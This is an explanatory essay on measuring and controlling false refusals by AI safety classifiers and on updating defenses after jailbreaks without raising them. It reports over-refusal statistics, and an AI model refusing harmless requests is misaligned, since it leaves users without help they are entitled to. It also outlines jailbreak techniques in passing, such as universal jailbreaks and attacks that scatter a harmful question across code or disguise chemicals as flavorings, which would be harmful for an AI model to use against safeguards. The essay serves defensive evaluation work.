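Judge models are fairly reliable at identifying refusals of harmless requests. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two judges' results correlated at 0.99 for false refusals but only at 0.36 for borderline harmful answers. A judge still needs a definition of refusal. Kim and Kim told their human raters to count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core of what the user wanted.

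One response per prompt isn't enough either, because models don't always respond to a prompt the same way. Jordan repeated harmless prompts that a model had refused. Over four attempts, 2% to 15% of these prompts, depending on the model, got both refusals and answers, or 22% to 35% under a looser way of handling disagreements between the judges. A developer who runs each prompt once before an update and once after it may therefore mistake random variation for an effect of the update.

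### How a test set wears out

A low refusal rate on a public test set is no longer meaningful if the model has trained on the prompts. Training on similar prompts can have the same effect. FalseReject includes about 15,000 training examples made by the same process as its test prompts, so a model trained on them may learn to recognize the prompts' style rather than what is harmless. Using a test set to choose a classifier's threshold also fits the classifier to that set, even if it never trained on the prompts.

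Test sets become outdated even without such training, because their makers usually select prompts that the models of the time refused, and newer models have different weaknesses. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) describes a method for rewriting prompts so that models wrongly refuse them. A year later, though, the six models in Jordan's test refused only 2% to 12% of the resulting set.

A developer can check whether a set of harmless prompts still works as a test by writing new prompts with the same method, keeping them private, and running both sets. If the defense refuses 2% of the old prompts and 10% of the new ones, the 2% is a poor measure of how often it refuses harmless requests. When replacing prompts, the developer should run both sets for at least one update to avoid mistaking a difference between the sets for a change in the defense.

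### Generating new prompts against a given model

A program can also search for false refusals in a particular model. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to predict which prompts the model will refuse. They then calculate how much each word contributes to that prediction, giving less weight to words that are common in English. A language model then writes new harmless prompts containing the three most influential words from a refused prompt. If the classifier predicts that the model will refuse a new prompt, that prompt goes back into the pool for another round. No word may appear more than 50 times.

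The method produced 450,000 prompts across 25 models. It revealed unexpected triggers, such as the word "sneak", which often made Qwen and Gemma models refuse. A developer who owns the classifier can skip the first step and read the classifier's risk scores directly.

The ORFuzz program instead selects prompts from different safety categories, alters them and learns which changes cause false refusals. About 7% of its attempts succeed. From its results, the team assembled 1,855 prompts that ten models refused 64% of the time on average. That figure does not measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal, because the program kept only prompts that models refused. Generated prompts are useful for finding patterns and comparing two versions of a defense.

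People should check a sample of the model-written test prompts for harm. *EVOREFUSE* has a model add many sensitive words to a prompt and then explain why the new prompt is harmless, but a model can also write a plausible explanation for a harmful prompt.

### Reports and retries

Users' reports, such as those Anthropic collects through its feedback buttons and appeal form, show false refusals that nobody thought to test for. A report can also explain what the user was trying to do, which may not be clear from the request alone.

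Counting reports of mistaken refusals doesn't measure the false refusal rate, because the people who report mistakes are unrepresentative, just as they are on online platforms. Attackers can also file reports, so if a developer loosened a classifier wherever complaints were common, attackers could choose where to weaken it. A reviewer should therefore check each report against the written policy before the developer trains on it.

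When logs show a refusal followed within minutes by a similar request that the model answers, the refused request may have been harmless. Misunderstood users and attackers both produce this pattern, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* recommends editing a message before retrying it.

The second request may also be for something different. Jordan rewrote 265 requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, as requests for explanations of the same topics. Models had refused each original at least some of the time, but they consistently answered 263 of the rewritten requests. If someone needed a working script and settled for an explanation, the exchange would look like a successful retry in the logs, even though the model never fulfilled the original request.

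To interpret a retry, a reviewer needs both requests and the answer to the second. If the answer contains what the user first requested and the material is harmless, the refusal was a mistake. If the material is harmful, the retry was a successful attack. If the answer contains something else, the reviewer has to judge the first request separately. The share of refusals that users follow with a retry can still give early warning of a problem. If it jumps among programmers the day after an update, someone should look at what changed.

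### Replaying recent traffic

A replay shows what an update would do to the requests people actually send. The developer runs recent traffic through the old and new versions and reviews only the requests they treat differently. Suppose the old classifier blocks 500 of 100,000 requests and the new one blocks 700:

| | New version blocks | New version allows |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version blocks** | 450 | 50 |
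| **Old version allows** | 250 | 99,250 |

Reviewers have to read only 300 requests. If they find that 240 of the 250 newly blocked requests and 45 of the 50 newly allowed ones are harmless, the update adds a net 195 false refusals per 100,000 requests. A replay could have measured the increase that Anthropic described only in words in June.

Many of the 450 requests that both versions block may be harmless, but a replay doesn't measure how many. It also leaves out people who stopped using the service or learned to avoid certain subjects. In a conversation, the comparison has to stop at the first message that the two versions treat differently, because the user's next message responded to what the old version did. If the update changes the model itself, the developer should also run the old version twice to see how many outcomes change by chance.

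Cunningham and colleagues used a related method, shadow deployment, in which a new classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. This method uses current requests and doesn't require a stored archive. But because users never see the classifier's decisions, it can't show how users or attackers would react to those decisions.

### Reviewing a random sample of blocks

A developer can estimate how many blocks are wrong by having people judge a random sample of blocked requests. Relying on complaints would bias the estimate, because whether a user complains can depend on their persistence, income or knowledge of the appeal form. In a random sample, every block is equally likely to be chosen, so the share of harmless requests in the sample is a fair estimate of the share among all blocks.

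Suppose a service receives two million requests a month and blocks 20,000. Reviewers read 500 randomly chosen blocked requests and judge 450 of them harmless. About 18,000 of the month's blocks were therefore wrong, with a 95% margin of error of roughly 500. The false refusal rate is about 0.9%.

If only 200 of the 20,000 blocked requests came from nurses, a simple random sample of 500 will include about five of those 200. The developer can instead review 100 blocked requests from nurses and 400 from everyone else. In the overall estimate, each sampled request from a nurse then counts as two and each of the others as 49.5. These weights keep the estimate unbiased because they account for each request's known chance of selection.

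The main weakness is the reviewers' judgment. In the ORFuzz study, people agreed only moderately about which prompts were harmful, so two reviewers should judge each request, and the developer should report their disagreements even if they are later resolved. The reviewers should also see some allowed requests, mixed in unlabeled, so that they don't assume every request is suspicious. They need to know the field, though even an expert can judge only whether the policy should permit a request, not what its sender intends.

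Reviewing also intrudes on users' privacy, because reviewers may read about someone's illness or an employer's unreleased code. The developer can reduce the intrusion by removing names, limiting access and deleting the sample afterward. Some customers may not allow anyone to read their data. If these include many hospitals and law firms, the developer will learn little from the sample about false refusals in medicine and law, where they may matter most.

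### Answering some requests that the defense would block

In low-risk areas, a developer could also answer a random one in 100 of the requests it would normally block, which is close to the remedy from the apple-tasting research. The developer could then compare users who got an answer with similar users who didn't. If the first group finishes its programming tasks much more often, the difference directly measures the harm done by a refusal, which the rule for choosing a threshold requires.

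But attackers can exploit the randomness. Someone who sends the same blocked request 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Making the random choice once for each account and subject, and keeping it, prevents this for a single account but not for an attacker who has many accounts. For weapons or working attack code, even one answer let through at random could be too dangerous.

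### How many requests to test

A defense that refuses none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless requests could still have a false refusal rate of about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no refusals is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. In general, if a defense refuses none of n requests, its false refusal rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A defense that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless questions could therefore still have a rate of about 1.2%. That bound applies only to questions of the same kind, because XSTest is not a random sample of real traffic.

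Detecting a change takes many more requests. To compare rates p₁ and p₂ with a separate random sample for each version, the developer needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

harmless requests per version. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Starting from a false refusal rate of 0.5%, this gives:

| New rate | Harmless requests needed per version |
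|---|---|
| 0.6% | about 86,000 |
| 0.7% | about 23,400 |
| 1.0% | about 4,700 |

Small increases can therefore pass unnoticed. Suppose five updates each add 0.1 percentage points, doubling the rate from 0.5% to 1%. A test with 23,400 requests per version would probably miss each increase, but comparing the newest version with the one from five updates ago would reveal the doubling with only 4,700 requests per version. Developers who want to detect drift should keep an old version and compare each new version with it as well as with the previous one.

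Running the same requests through both versions also reduces the number needed to detect the rise from 0.5% to 0.7%. If outcomes change in the same proportions as in the replay example, about 5,900 harmless requests are enough, a quarter of what separate samples would need. But a group that sends 1% of the traffic would contribute only about 59 of them, so the developer has to sample small groups separately.

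A rise in refusals can be real even if it isn't statistically significant. NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers block 95% of AI jailbreak attempts* describes the 0.38-point rise in refusals under Anthropic's 2025 classifiers as insignificant, based on 5,000 conversations. With two separate samples of 5,000 requests each, a developer would detect a rise from 0.5% to 0.7% only about a quarter of the time.

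### How reported rates mislead

The share of sessions that contain a block can be much higher than the share of requests blocked. If every session contains 20 requests and the defense blocks each request with a probability of 0.25%, about 4.9% of sessions contain a block. If the same share of sessions had every request blocked, 4.9% of requests would be blocked. Anthropic's statement that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions fits both cases. *It blocked us at 'hello'* reports that the company didn't immediately respond to a request for figures on refusals.

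The share of harmless requests that a defense blocks is also easy to confuse with the share of its blocks that are wrong. In the random review above, the defense blocked only 0.9% of harmless requests, but those requests made up 90% of everything it blocked. A critic could accurately quote the 90% and the company the 0.9%.

Figures for false blocks often include correct ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.38% for the 2025 classifiers as a flag rate, which includes correct flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* calls it an increase in refusals of harmless queries, and United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* converts it to roughly one in 260 legitimate queries. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, correct blocks account for at most 0.01 of the 0.38 percentage points, so the error is small. But they could make up a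 fifth of the newer system's 0.05%, which makes the error matter more as classifiers improve.

A defense can refuse few requests on average and still be of little use to one profession, as the cyber defense competition showed. Fable 5's refusal rate per session was low, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards cut its score on a graduate-level science test from 93% to 56%. If blocked questions counted as wrong and were no harder than the rest, the safeguards blocked about 40% of the test.

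Combining both kinds of error in one score causes a similar problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones. The index helps people choose a model, but such a score can rise while false refusals increase, if resistance to attacks improves enough. Anyone maintaining a defense therefore needs the two rates separately.

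People may also disagree about which requests are harmless. Anthropic defines a false positive as a block on content outside the categories it means to restrict. Its biology classifier deliberately covers virology, so blocking a virologist's legitimate question doesn't count as a false positive. The company could therefore lower its false positive rate by restricting more subjects, without unblocking any requests. Publishing two rates would prevent this, one measured against the developer's policy and the other against the judgment of independent experts in the field.

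## Updating a defense after an attack without raising false refusals

A developer who can measure false refusals can also stop them from rising when an attack forces an update. The update then takes six steps:

1. Find out how broad the attack is.
2. Write variants of it, along with harmless requests that resemble them.
3. Retrain the defense on both.
4. Reset the threshold so that the false refusal rate returns to the agreed limit.
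5. Compare the old and new versions on recent traffic.
6. Release the new version, with an end date for any emergency rule.

Resetting the threshold is what breaks the ratchet, and the idea behind it is much older than AI.

### Fixing one error and minimizing the other

In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out how to design a test when one kind of error has a fixed maximum. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the standard form, which is to maximize the chance of detection while keeping the chance of a false alarm at or below a level α. For a defense, α is the limit on false refusals that the developer chose before the attack. *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints* (2011) points out that ordinary training instead minimizes a weighted sum of both errors. A large gain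 on attacks can then outweigh a rise in false refusals, whereas a fixed limit rules out any rise above α.

Neyman and Pearson proved that the best rule divides how common a request is among harmful requests by how common it is among harmless ones, and blocks the request if this ratio exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff is the value at which false refusals just reach the limit. In the toy classifier from earlier, the ratio for a request with risk score s is s/(1 − s). This ratio rises with the score, so no other rule based on the score can do better than blocking requests whose score is above a threshold.

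Suppose the limit is 16%. False refusals are (1 − t)², so the threshold t has to be 0.6, and the classifier misses t², or 36%, of attacks. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but exceed the limit, so the developer has to improve the classifier instead. Suppose retraining produces a sharper one, with false refusals of (1 − t)³ and misses of t³. The developer can use the improvement in several ways:

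| Classifier | Threshold | False refusals | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.60 | 16% | 36% |
| Sharper, same threshold | 0.60 | 6% | 22% |
| Sharper, reset to the limit | 0.46 | 16% | 10% |
| Sharper, same misses as before | 0.71 | 2% | 36% |

Now suppose retraining raises every score without separating the two groups any better. At the old threshold, the new classifier catches more attacks and looks like an improvement. When the developer resets the threshold to the 16% limit, misses return to 36%. The developer can therefore use the reset to check whether the classifier has learned to recognize attacks or has only become stricter.

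Choosing a limit also means judging how bad a miss is compared with a false refusal. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a limit of 16% is the best choice for the old classifier only if a miss is as bad as about 670 false refusals. A developer who finds that ratio absurd should change the limit before the next attack.

A developer can also set a limit on missed attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) treats the share of attacks missed as the risk and the share of harmless requests allowed as the utility. Limiting misses makes sense where a single one could be disastrous, but any weakness in the classifier then leads to more refusals of harmless requests. To miss no more than 5% of attacks, the old toy classifier would have to refuse 60% of harmless requests, and the sharper one 25%.

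### Finding out how broad the attack is

An attack reported only once may use a trick that works for any harmful request or a wording that works for only one. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) automated a check for this in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Their system separates the jailbreak from the harmful request inside it and substitutes ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm. It sends the new prompts to a small model, and a moderation tool labels the answers.

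If the model refuses the new requests, the jailbreak is weak or the prompt never contained one. If every answer contains the same kind of harm as the original, the model is ignoring the new requests, and the prompt works only for its original purpose. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a universal jailbreak.

The check identified 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. Some false alarms occurred because words such as "wound" or "abuse" set off the moderation tool. Others occurred because the small model had answered a harmful request that contained no jailbreak. A developer should therefore first send the harmful request without the jailbreak. If the model answers it, the problem is in the model's ordinary refusals, and a filter for the jailbreak's wording won't fix it.

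The developer can also make the same substitution with a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe. If the defense already blocks the jailbreak with that request inside it, the defense is reacting to the jailbreak's form. Blocking that form more widely would then mostly add false refusals.

A developer who mistakes a narrow attack for a broad one will block a whole style of writing, such as role-play. The defense then refuses more harmless requests in that style but catches hardly any more attacks. If the developer instead mistakes a broad attack for a narrow one and fixes only the reported request, attackers will soon use the same jailbreak with a different subject.

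### Writing variants and harmless counterparts

A classifier can't learn much from one example of an attack, so developers generate variants of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six kinds of jailbreak. They gave the defense a few successful examples of each kind and had a language model write 1,000 variants per kind, using the same strategy to request other harmful things. With their best method and one example of each kind, the average attack success rate was 12% without variants and about 1.3% with all 1,000 per kind.

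Some of the variants were harmless. One was supposed to request bomb instructions but asked how to use household items to make a device that could warn a community in an emergency. Another was supposed to ask how to break into a network but asked how to ensure secure access to one. If the developer labels such requests as attacks, the classifier learns to refuse emergency planners and network administrators.

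Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they built Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. They used a language model to generate attacks, and classifiers trained on all the attacks that seemed to succeed refused too many harmless requests. Many of those attacks had produced answers that sounded harmful but didn't address the original question. The team then kept an attack only if the answer contained enough of the information that a model without safeguards would give.

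They also added nearly as many harmless questions about the same dangerous subjects, such as what sarin gas is and how civilians can protect themselves from chemical weapons. The attacks and these questions together usually made up less than 2% of the training data.

Other harmless data came from the permitted categories in the classifier's written rules, such as school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and the handling of household chemicals. These categories also include crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting, which other defenses are supposed to handle. Adding training data from these categories improved the classifier's resistance to attacks by more than 40%, compared with using only a fixed pool of harmless text.

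Harmless examples help to stop attacks. The team chose thresholds that kept false refusals within fixed limits, and a classifier that gives harmless requests lower scores can use a lower threshold within the same limits. It then catches more attacks, as the sharper classifier does in the toy example. Removing any one group of permitted categories made the classifiers worse, whether the group was harmless chemistry, harmless requests on other subjects or crimes unrelated to chemistry.

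In early experiments, the team also looked for harmless subjects that one version of the classifier refused too often, added them to the permitted list and retrained the classifier to correct these mistakes. Developers can thus use false refusals to update the training data, just as they use reports of jailbreaks that the classifier missed.

Harmless counterparts can be too similar to attacks. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks and the harmless questions paired with them out of their later chemical-weapons classifiers, because some of those questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the labels unreliable. A developer can spot this problem when two reviewers using the same policy keep labeling the same examples differently. The policy then needs a clearer rule for those examples before the classifier can learn to tell them apart.

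The harmless counterparts also have to match the attack's form, and the question about sarin does not. Gupta and colleagues mixed in attack-like harmless requests one to one, which prevented many false refusals but allowed some attacks to succeed again.

Finally, the developer should keep some original attacks out of training, together with all their variants and counterparts. If variants of one attack appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can do well on the test by recognizing near copies.

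### Retraining the classifier

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of learning from the reported attacks. They used each to protect three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones. They then tested new attacks of the same kinds and altered versions, such as a jailbreak in Morse code when the reported attacks had used only simpler ciphers.

| Method | Attacks of the same kind | Altered versions |
|---|---|---|
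| Retrain the classifier | Success falls more than 240-fold | Success falls more than 15-fold |
| Write text patterns that match the attacks | Success falls more than 15-fold | Much less effective than on the same kind |
| Train a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Success falls | Much less effective than on the same kind |
| Show the classifier the five most similar known attacks | Success falls | Keeps more of its effect than the two methods above |
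| Add a reminder to the user's prompt | Success falls | Sometimes more effective than on the same kind |

The specific figures are for defenses that had seen one example of each jailbreak. All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests from WildChat. Retraining the classifier caused the smallest increase, but it was also the only method for which the team reset the threshold to match the original refusal rate.

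In the text-pattern defense, a language model writes a pattern for each attack, tests it on a fixed list of harmless prompts, and rewrites it if it blocks any of them. The defense blocks any request that matches at least one pattern, so by design each new pattern can only add blocks. The test catches a pattern that blocks harmless requests only if it blocks a prompt on the list.

The small increase in refusals is weak evidence that the retrained classifier would accept harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. The team also took the harmless training data from WildChat, so the classifier may partly have learned what WildChat requests look like, as Peng and colleagues point out. Moderation tools had already removed inappropriate requests from that data, and probably many harmless ones that resemble attacks.

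Piet and colleagues studied retraining over a longer period. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. The miss rate of a classifier trained on the first month of data rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

They then retrained the classifier every week on its own labels. Each version labeled that week's new requests as attacks or harmless, and the next version trained on those labels and all the earlier data. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, this cut the share of attacks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining every week on correct human labels did no better. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that each version could still detect most of the next week's attacks.

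This classifier kept up without becoming stricter because it also learned from each week's harmless requests. To save computing power, the team tried retraining it only on the half of the data it was least sure about. At 1% false positives, that version caught 97.8% of attacks, compared with 99.8% for retraining on everything and 98.0% for never retraining. Leaving out the easy cases may therefore make a classifier worse than it was before retraining.

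The method needs enough human-labeled data at the start. With one week of it instead of a month, the self-trained classifier couldn't get its false positive rate down to 0.1%. At 0.3% it caught 97.3% of attacks, and when the team retrained it only every two months, it did no better than a classifier that was never retrained.

The classifier also works poorly against unfamiliar attacks. Piet and colleagues tested it on two automated attack methods that were absent from the data, and it caught only 14% of the successful attacks from one and 10% from the other. The substitution check caught 79% and 51%, so the two tools complement each other. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't adapt to the classifier, and they covered only jailbreaks that fit in a single message, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

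The 0.1% also depends on knowing which requests are harmless. The team had the correct labels, so it could measure misses at exactly that rate. A deployed classifier that trains on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, because a harmless request it wrongly blocks one week becomes an example of an attack the next. Refusals would then rise for several weeks in one group of users without any new attack. A small weekly sample labeled by people is enough to detect this.

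### Resetting the threshold

After retraining, the developer finds the threshold at which the new classifier refuses the agreed share of harmless requests. These requests have to be new to the classifier, because it usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data. Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the training data, which tends to make it too low and may be one reason why refusals still rose slightly.

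Statisticians have a general procedure for this, called the umbrella algorithm because it covers any method that produces scores. In *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking*, it sets the threshold using only left-out examples of the class it has to protect, here harmless requests. It uses left-out attacks only to measure misses, so even a dramatic new attack can't move the threshold.

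The developer also needs to allow for chance. Suppose the limit is 0.5% and the sample contains 10,000 harmless requests. If the developer picks the threshold that blocks 50 of them, the true false refusal rate will be above the limit about half the time. To be 95% sure of staying within it, the developer should pick a threshold that blocks no more than about 38.

With small samples, the uncertainty is much greater. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) uses 192 legitimate replies to set the threshold for a filter on AI agents' messages, allowing at most three false alerts (1.6%). The true rate could still be about 4%. But the rule was fixed before the data came in, so the results on attacks couldn't influence it.

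*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) gives a more general guarantee. With m harmless examples, the false positive rate exceeds its target by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, this margin is 1.4 percentage points, which is far too loose for a limit of 0.5%. Counting the blocked examples directly, as above, gives a much tighter bound.

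A developer who cautiously aims for 38 blocks instead of 50 will miss slightly more attacks. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (2015) describes a proof that more data doesn't always eliminate these extra misses. If a learner picks the candidate with the fewest errors on its data but must also keep the protected error strictly within the limit, its misses aren't guaranteed to approach the lowest possible level. Allowing a tiny overshoot solves the problem, so a limit of "0.5%, or 0.52% at most" can be more practical than an absolute one.

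A defense calibrated to a refusal limit on public data may refuse real users' requests more or less often than that limit. The systems that Cunningham and colleagues calibrated on WildChat refused less of Anthropic's real traffic than the limit allowed, but they could exceed the limit on a service with many biologists.

Sometimes the new attack gets through again once the threshold is reset to meet the limit on false refusals. The classifier then can't yet distinguish the attack from harmless requests, and the update had seemed to work only because it blocked both. The developer can write better harmless counterparts to the attack, give the classifier more information or ask for a temporary exception to the limit.

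### Training a model that has no threshold

Refusals trained into a model have no threshold to reset, so the developer has to limit false refusals during training. In reinforcement learning, the developer can do this by lowering the model's reward when it refuses a harmless request.

One way to limit false refusals during an update is to grade the model's answers with written rules, a method OpenAI introduced in 2024 as rule-based rewards. A grading model checks simple statements about each answer, such as whether it refuses or lectures the user, and training adds or subtracts points depending on the kind of request. A refusal, for example, earns points if the request is harmful and loses points if it is harmless. Suppose a harmful answer loses four points, a needless refusal loses one, and correct responses earn none. The model then scores best by refusing whenever the chance of harm exceeds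 one in five. The penalties play the same role as the losses assigned to each kind of error in the rule for choosing a threshold.

These penalties can stop working when the training data changes. Suppose the model gains a point for each correct response and loses one for each mistake. If half the prompts are attacks, a model that refuses everything scores zero on average. If the developer adds attacks until they make up 90% of the prompts, the same model averages 0.8 points under the same scoring. A developer who adds attacks therefore has to add harmless prompts as well or increase the penalty for refusing them.

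Safe RLHF, the method from 2023 that rates helpfulness and harmlessness separately, adjusts its penalty automatically. It tries to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a limit, by maximizing

helpfulness − λ × (harm − limit)

The multiplier λ is the weight of the penalty. It rises while harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it, so the developer doesn't have to guess the right weight in advance. However, the method limits harm and leaves false refusals to settle wherever they may. To keep false refusals fixed, a developer would reverse the roles and maximize

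attacks resisted − λ × (false refusal rate − limit)

If the limit is 2% and the model refuses 5% of harmless prompts, λ rises and training pushes the model toward answering. Once the refusal rate falls below 2%, λ falls and training again gives more weight to resisting attacks.

The multiplier reacts only after the model has gone over the limit, so the false refusal rate can swing, and the developer may stop training while it is too high. The limit also applies only to an average, so a model can meet it by answering thousands of easy questions about cooking while refusing most harmless questions about poisons. To prevent this, the developer needs a separate limit and multiplier for harmless requests that resemble attacks.

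Self-play makes false refusals harder to prevent because the attacks keep changing. MAGIC and GPT-Red also train the defending model on harmless tasks, but if those tasks stay the same while the attacks improve, the model can learn to complete those tasks and refuse everything else that looks unusual.

A developer could also reward the attacking model for writing harmless requests that the defender refuses. Self-play would then search for false refusals as well as missed attacks. A separate judge would have to confirm that these requests are harmless, because otherwise the attacker could earn the reward by writing harmful requests that the defender rightly refuses. If the method fails, refusals rise on newly written harmless requests that resemble attacks, while they stay near zero on the old harmless prompts.

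### Comparing versions before release

The developer now replays recent traffic through the old and new versions to compare their false refusal rates on harmless requests. Recent traffic will contain few examples of the new attack, so the developer has to measure each version's miss rate on the left-out variants.

After the 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers, testers found two new kinds of attack. In one, they scattered a harmful question across harmless-looking pieces of code and told the model to put it back together. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemicals food flavorings. That version had one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and neither the scattered question nor the disguised answer looked harmful on its own.

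Cunningham and colleagues built a classifier that reads the answer together with the request, rather than lowering both thresholds, and kept refusals on WildChat at 0.1%. They later reduced the compute this required by first screening the traffic with a classifier that uses less compute.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost compared with the old system |
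|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Cheaper classifier screens first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Testers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt in the second system as in the first, and the share of real traffic it refused fell by almost half. Giving the classifier more information improved both error rates, which lowering the threshold can't do.

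The difference in false refusals is more certain than the difference in robustness. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the second about a quarter of the time. The final version's count of one vulnerability could also reflect chance, and the systems guarded different models, which makes their robustness harder to compare. There is good evidence that Anthropic reduced refusals without losing much robustness, but weaker evidence that robustness improved as much as the rates suggest.

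A low average rate of false refusals can hide a high rate for one kind of request. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test, but 26% of those from a much harder, graduate-level test. Among ordinary users' chemistry questions in WildChat, the model itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer harmless requests at the same level of robustness. A developer whose classifier does much worse on one kind of request may therefore need a more capable classifier rather than a different threshold.

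Even a careful comparison can miss problems, because users and attackers react to the new version. The developer can release it to a small share of users first and compare how often it refuses their requests with how often the old version refuses everyone else's. If the new version blocks far more live requests than expected from the earlier comparison, the recent traffic was not representative, or something else in the system has changed.

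### Emergency rules and their end dates

The strongest objection to a fixed limit on false refusals is that it can leave a dangerous attack working. In the toy example, the old classifier misses 36% of attacks at its limit. If one of those attacks produced usable instructions for a nerve agent, it would be irresponsible to wait several weeks for a better classifier just to keep the false refusal rate unchanged. The limit also doesn't indicate how many attacks get through, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes.

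The developer can handle this with a temporary exception. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day, and an emergency rule raises false refusals from 0.5% to 3%. Over five days, the rule causes 125,000 additional false refusals, which may be acceptable if it closes a serious vulnerability. If nobody removes the rule, it causes more than nine million in a year, most of them after the classifier has learned to stop the attack without the rule.

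An exception can also be narrow. Blocking all questions about one toxin for a week affects far fewer people than lowering the threshold for everyone. If the check of the attack's breadth shows that a jailbreak works for only one subject, only that subject needs to be blocked.

Each emergency rule should come with a short record that names the attack it stops, the person responsible, the false refusals it causes and the date it expires. If a rule has no expiry date, someone has to argue for less protection to remove it. Suppose a developer adds one undated rule a month, and each adds 0.1 percentage points of false refusals. After two years, the rules together add 2.4 points. If each rule instead expires after a month and the developer renews half of the expiring rules, only about two are in force at any time, and together they add 0.2 points.

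Before the date, the developer should run the original attack and new variants through the retrained classifier with the rule switched off. If the classifier stops them, the developer can remove the rule. Otherwise, the developer can renew it, but should first count the requests that only this rule blocks and review a sample. The rule may be worth keeping for another month if it still stops attacks, but not if it blocks only harmless requests, even if the original attack was frightening.

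End dates on rules fail if people renew them routinely. Signs of this are rules renewed several times for the same reason and a rising average age of the rules in force. Routine renewal is less likely if whoever renews a rule must first measure how many harmless requests it blocked in the past month.

Some dangers don't fit this procedure. Peng and colleagues warn that responding quickly may not be enough when a single harmful answer can do great damage, because the first successful attack comes before any update. For such subjects, the developer needs a wide safety margin from the start, with a higher limit on false refusals and its own review date. Temporary exceptions are for attacks that nobody expected. If the same subject keeps needing one, its permanent limit is probably too low.
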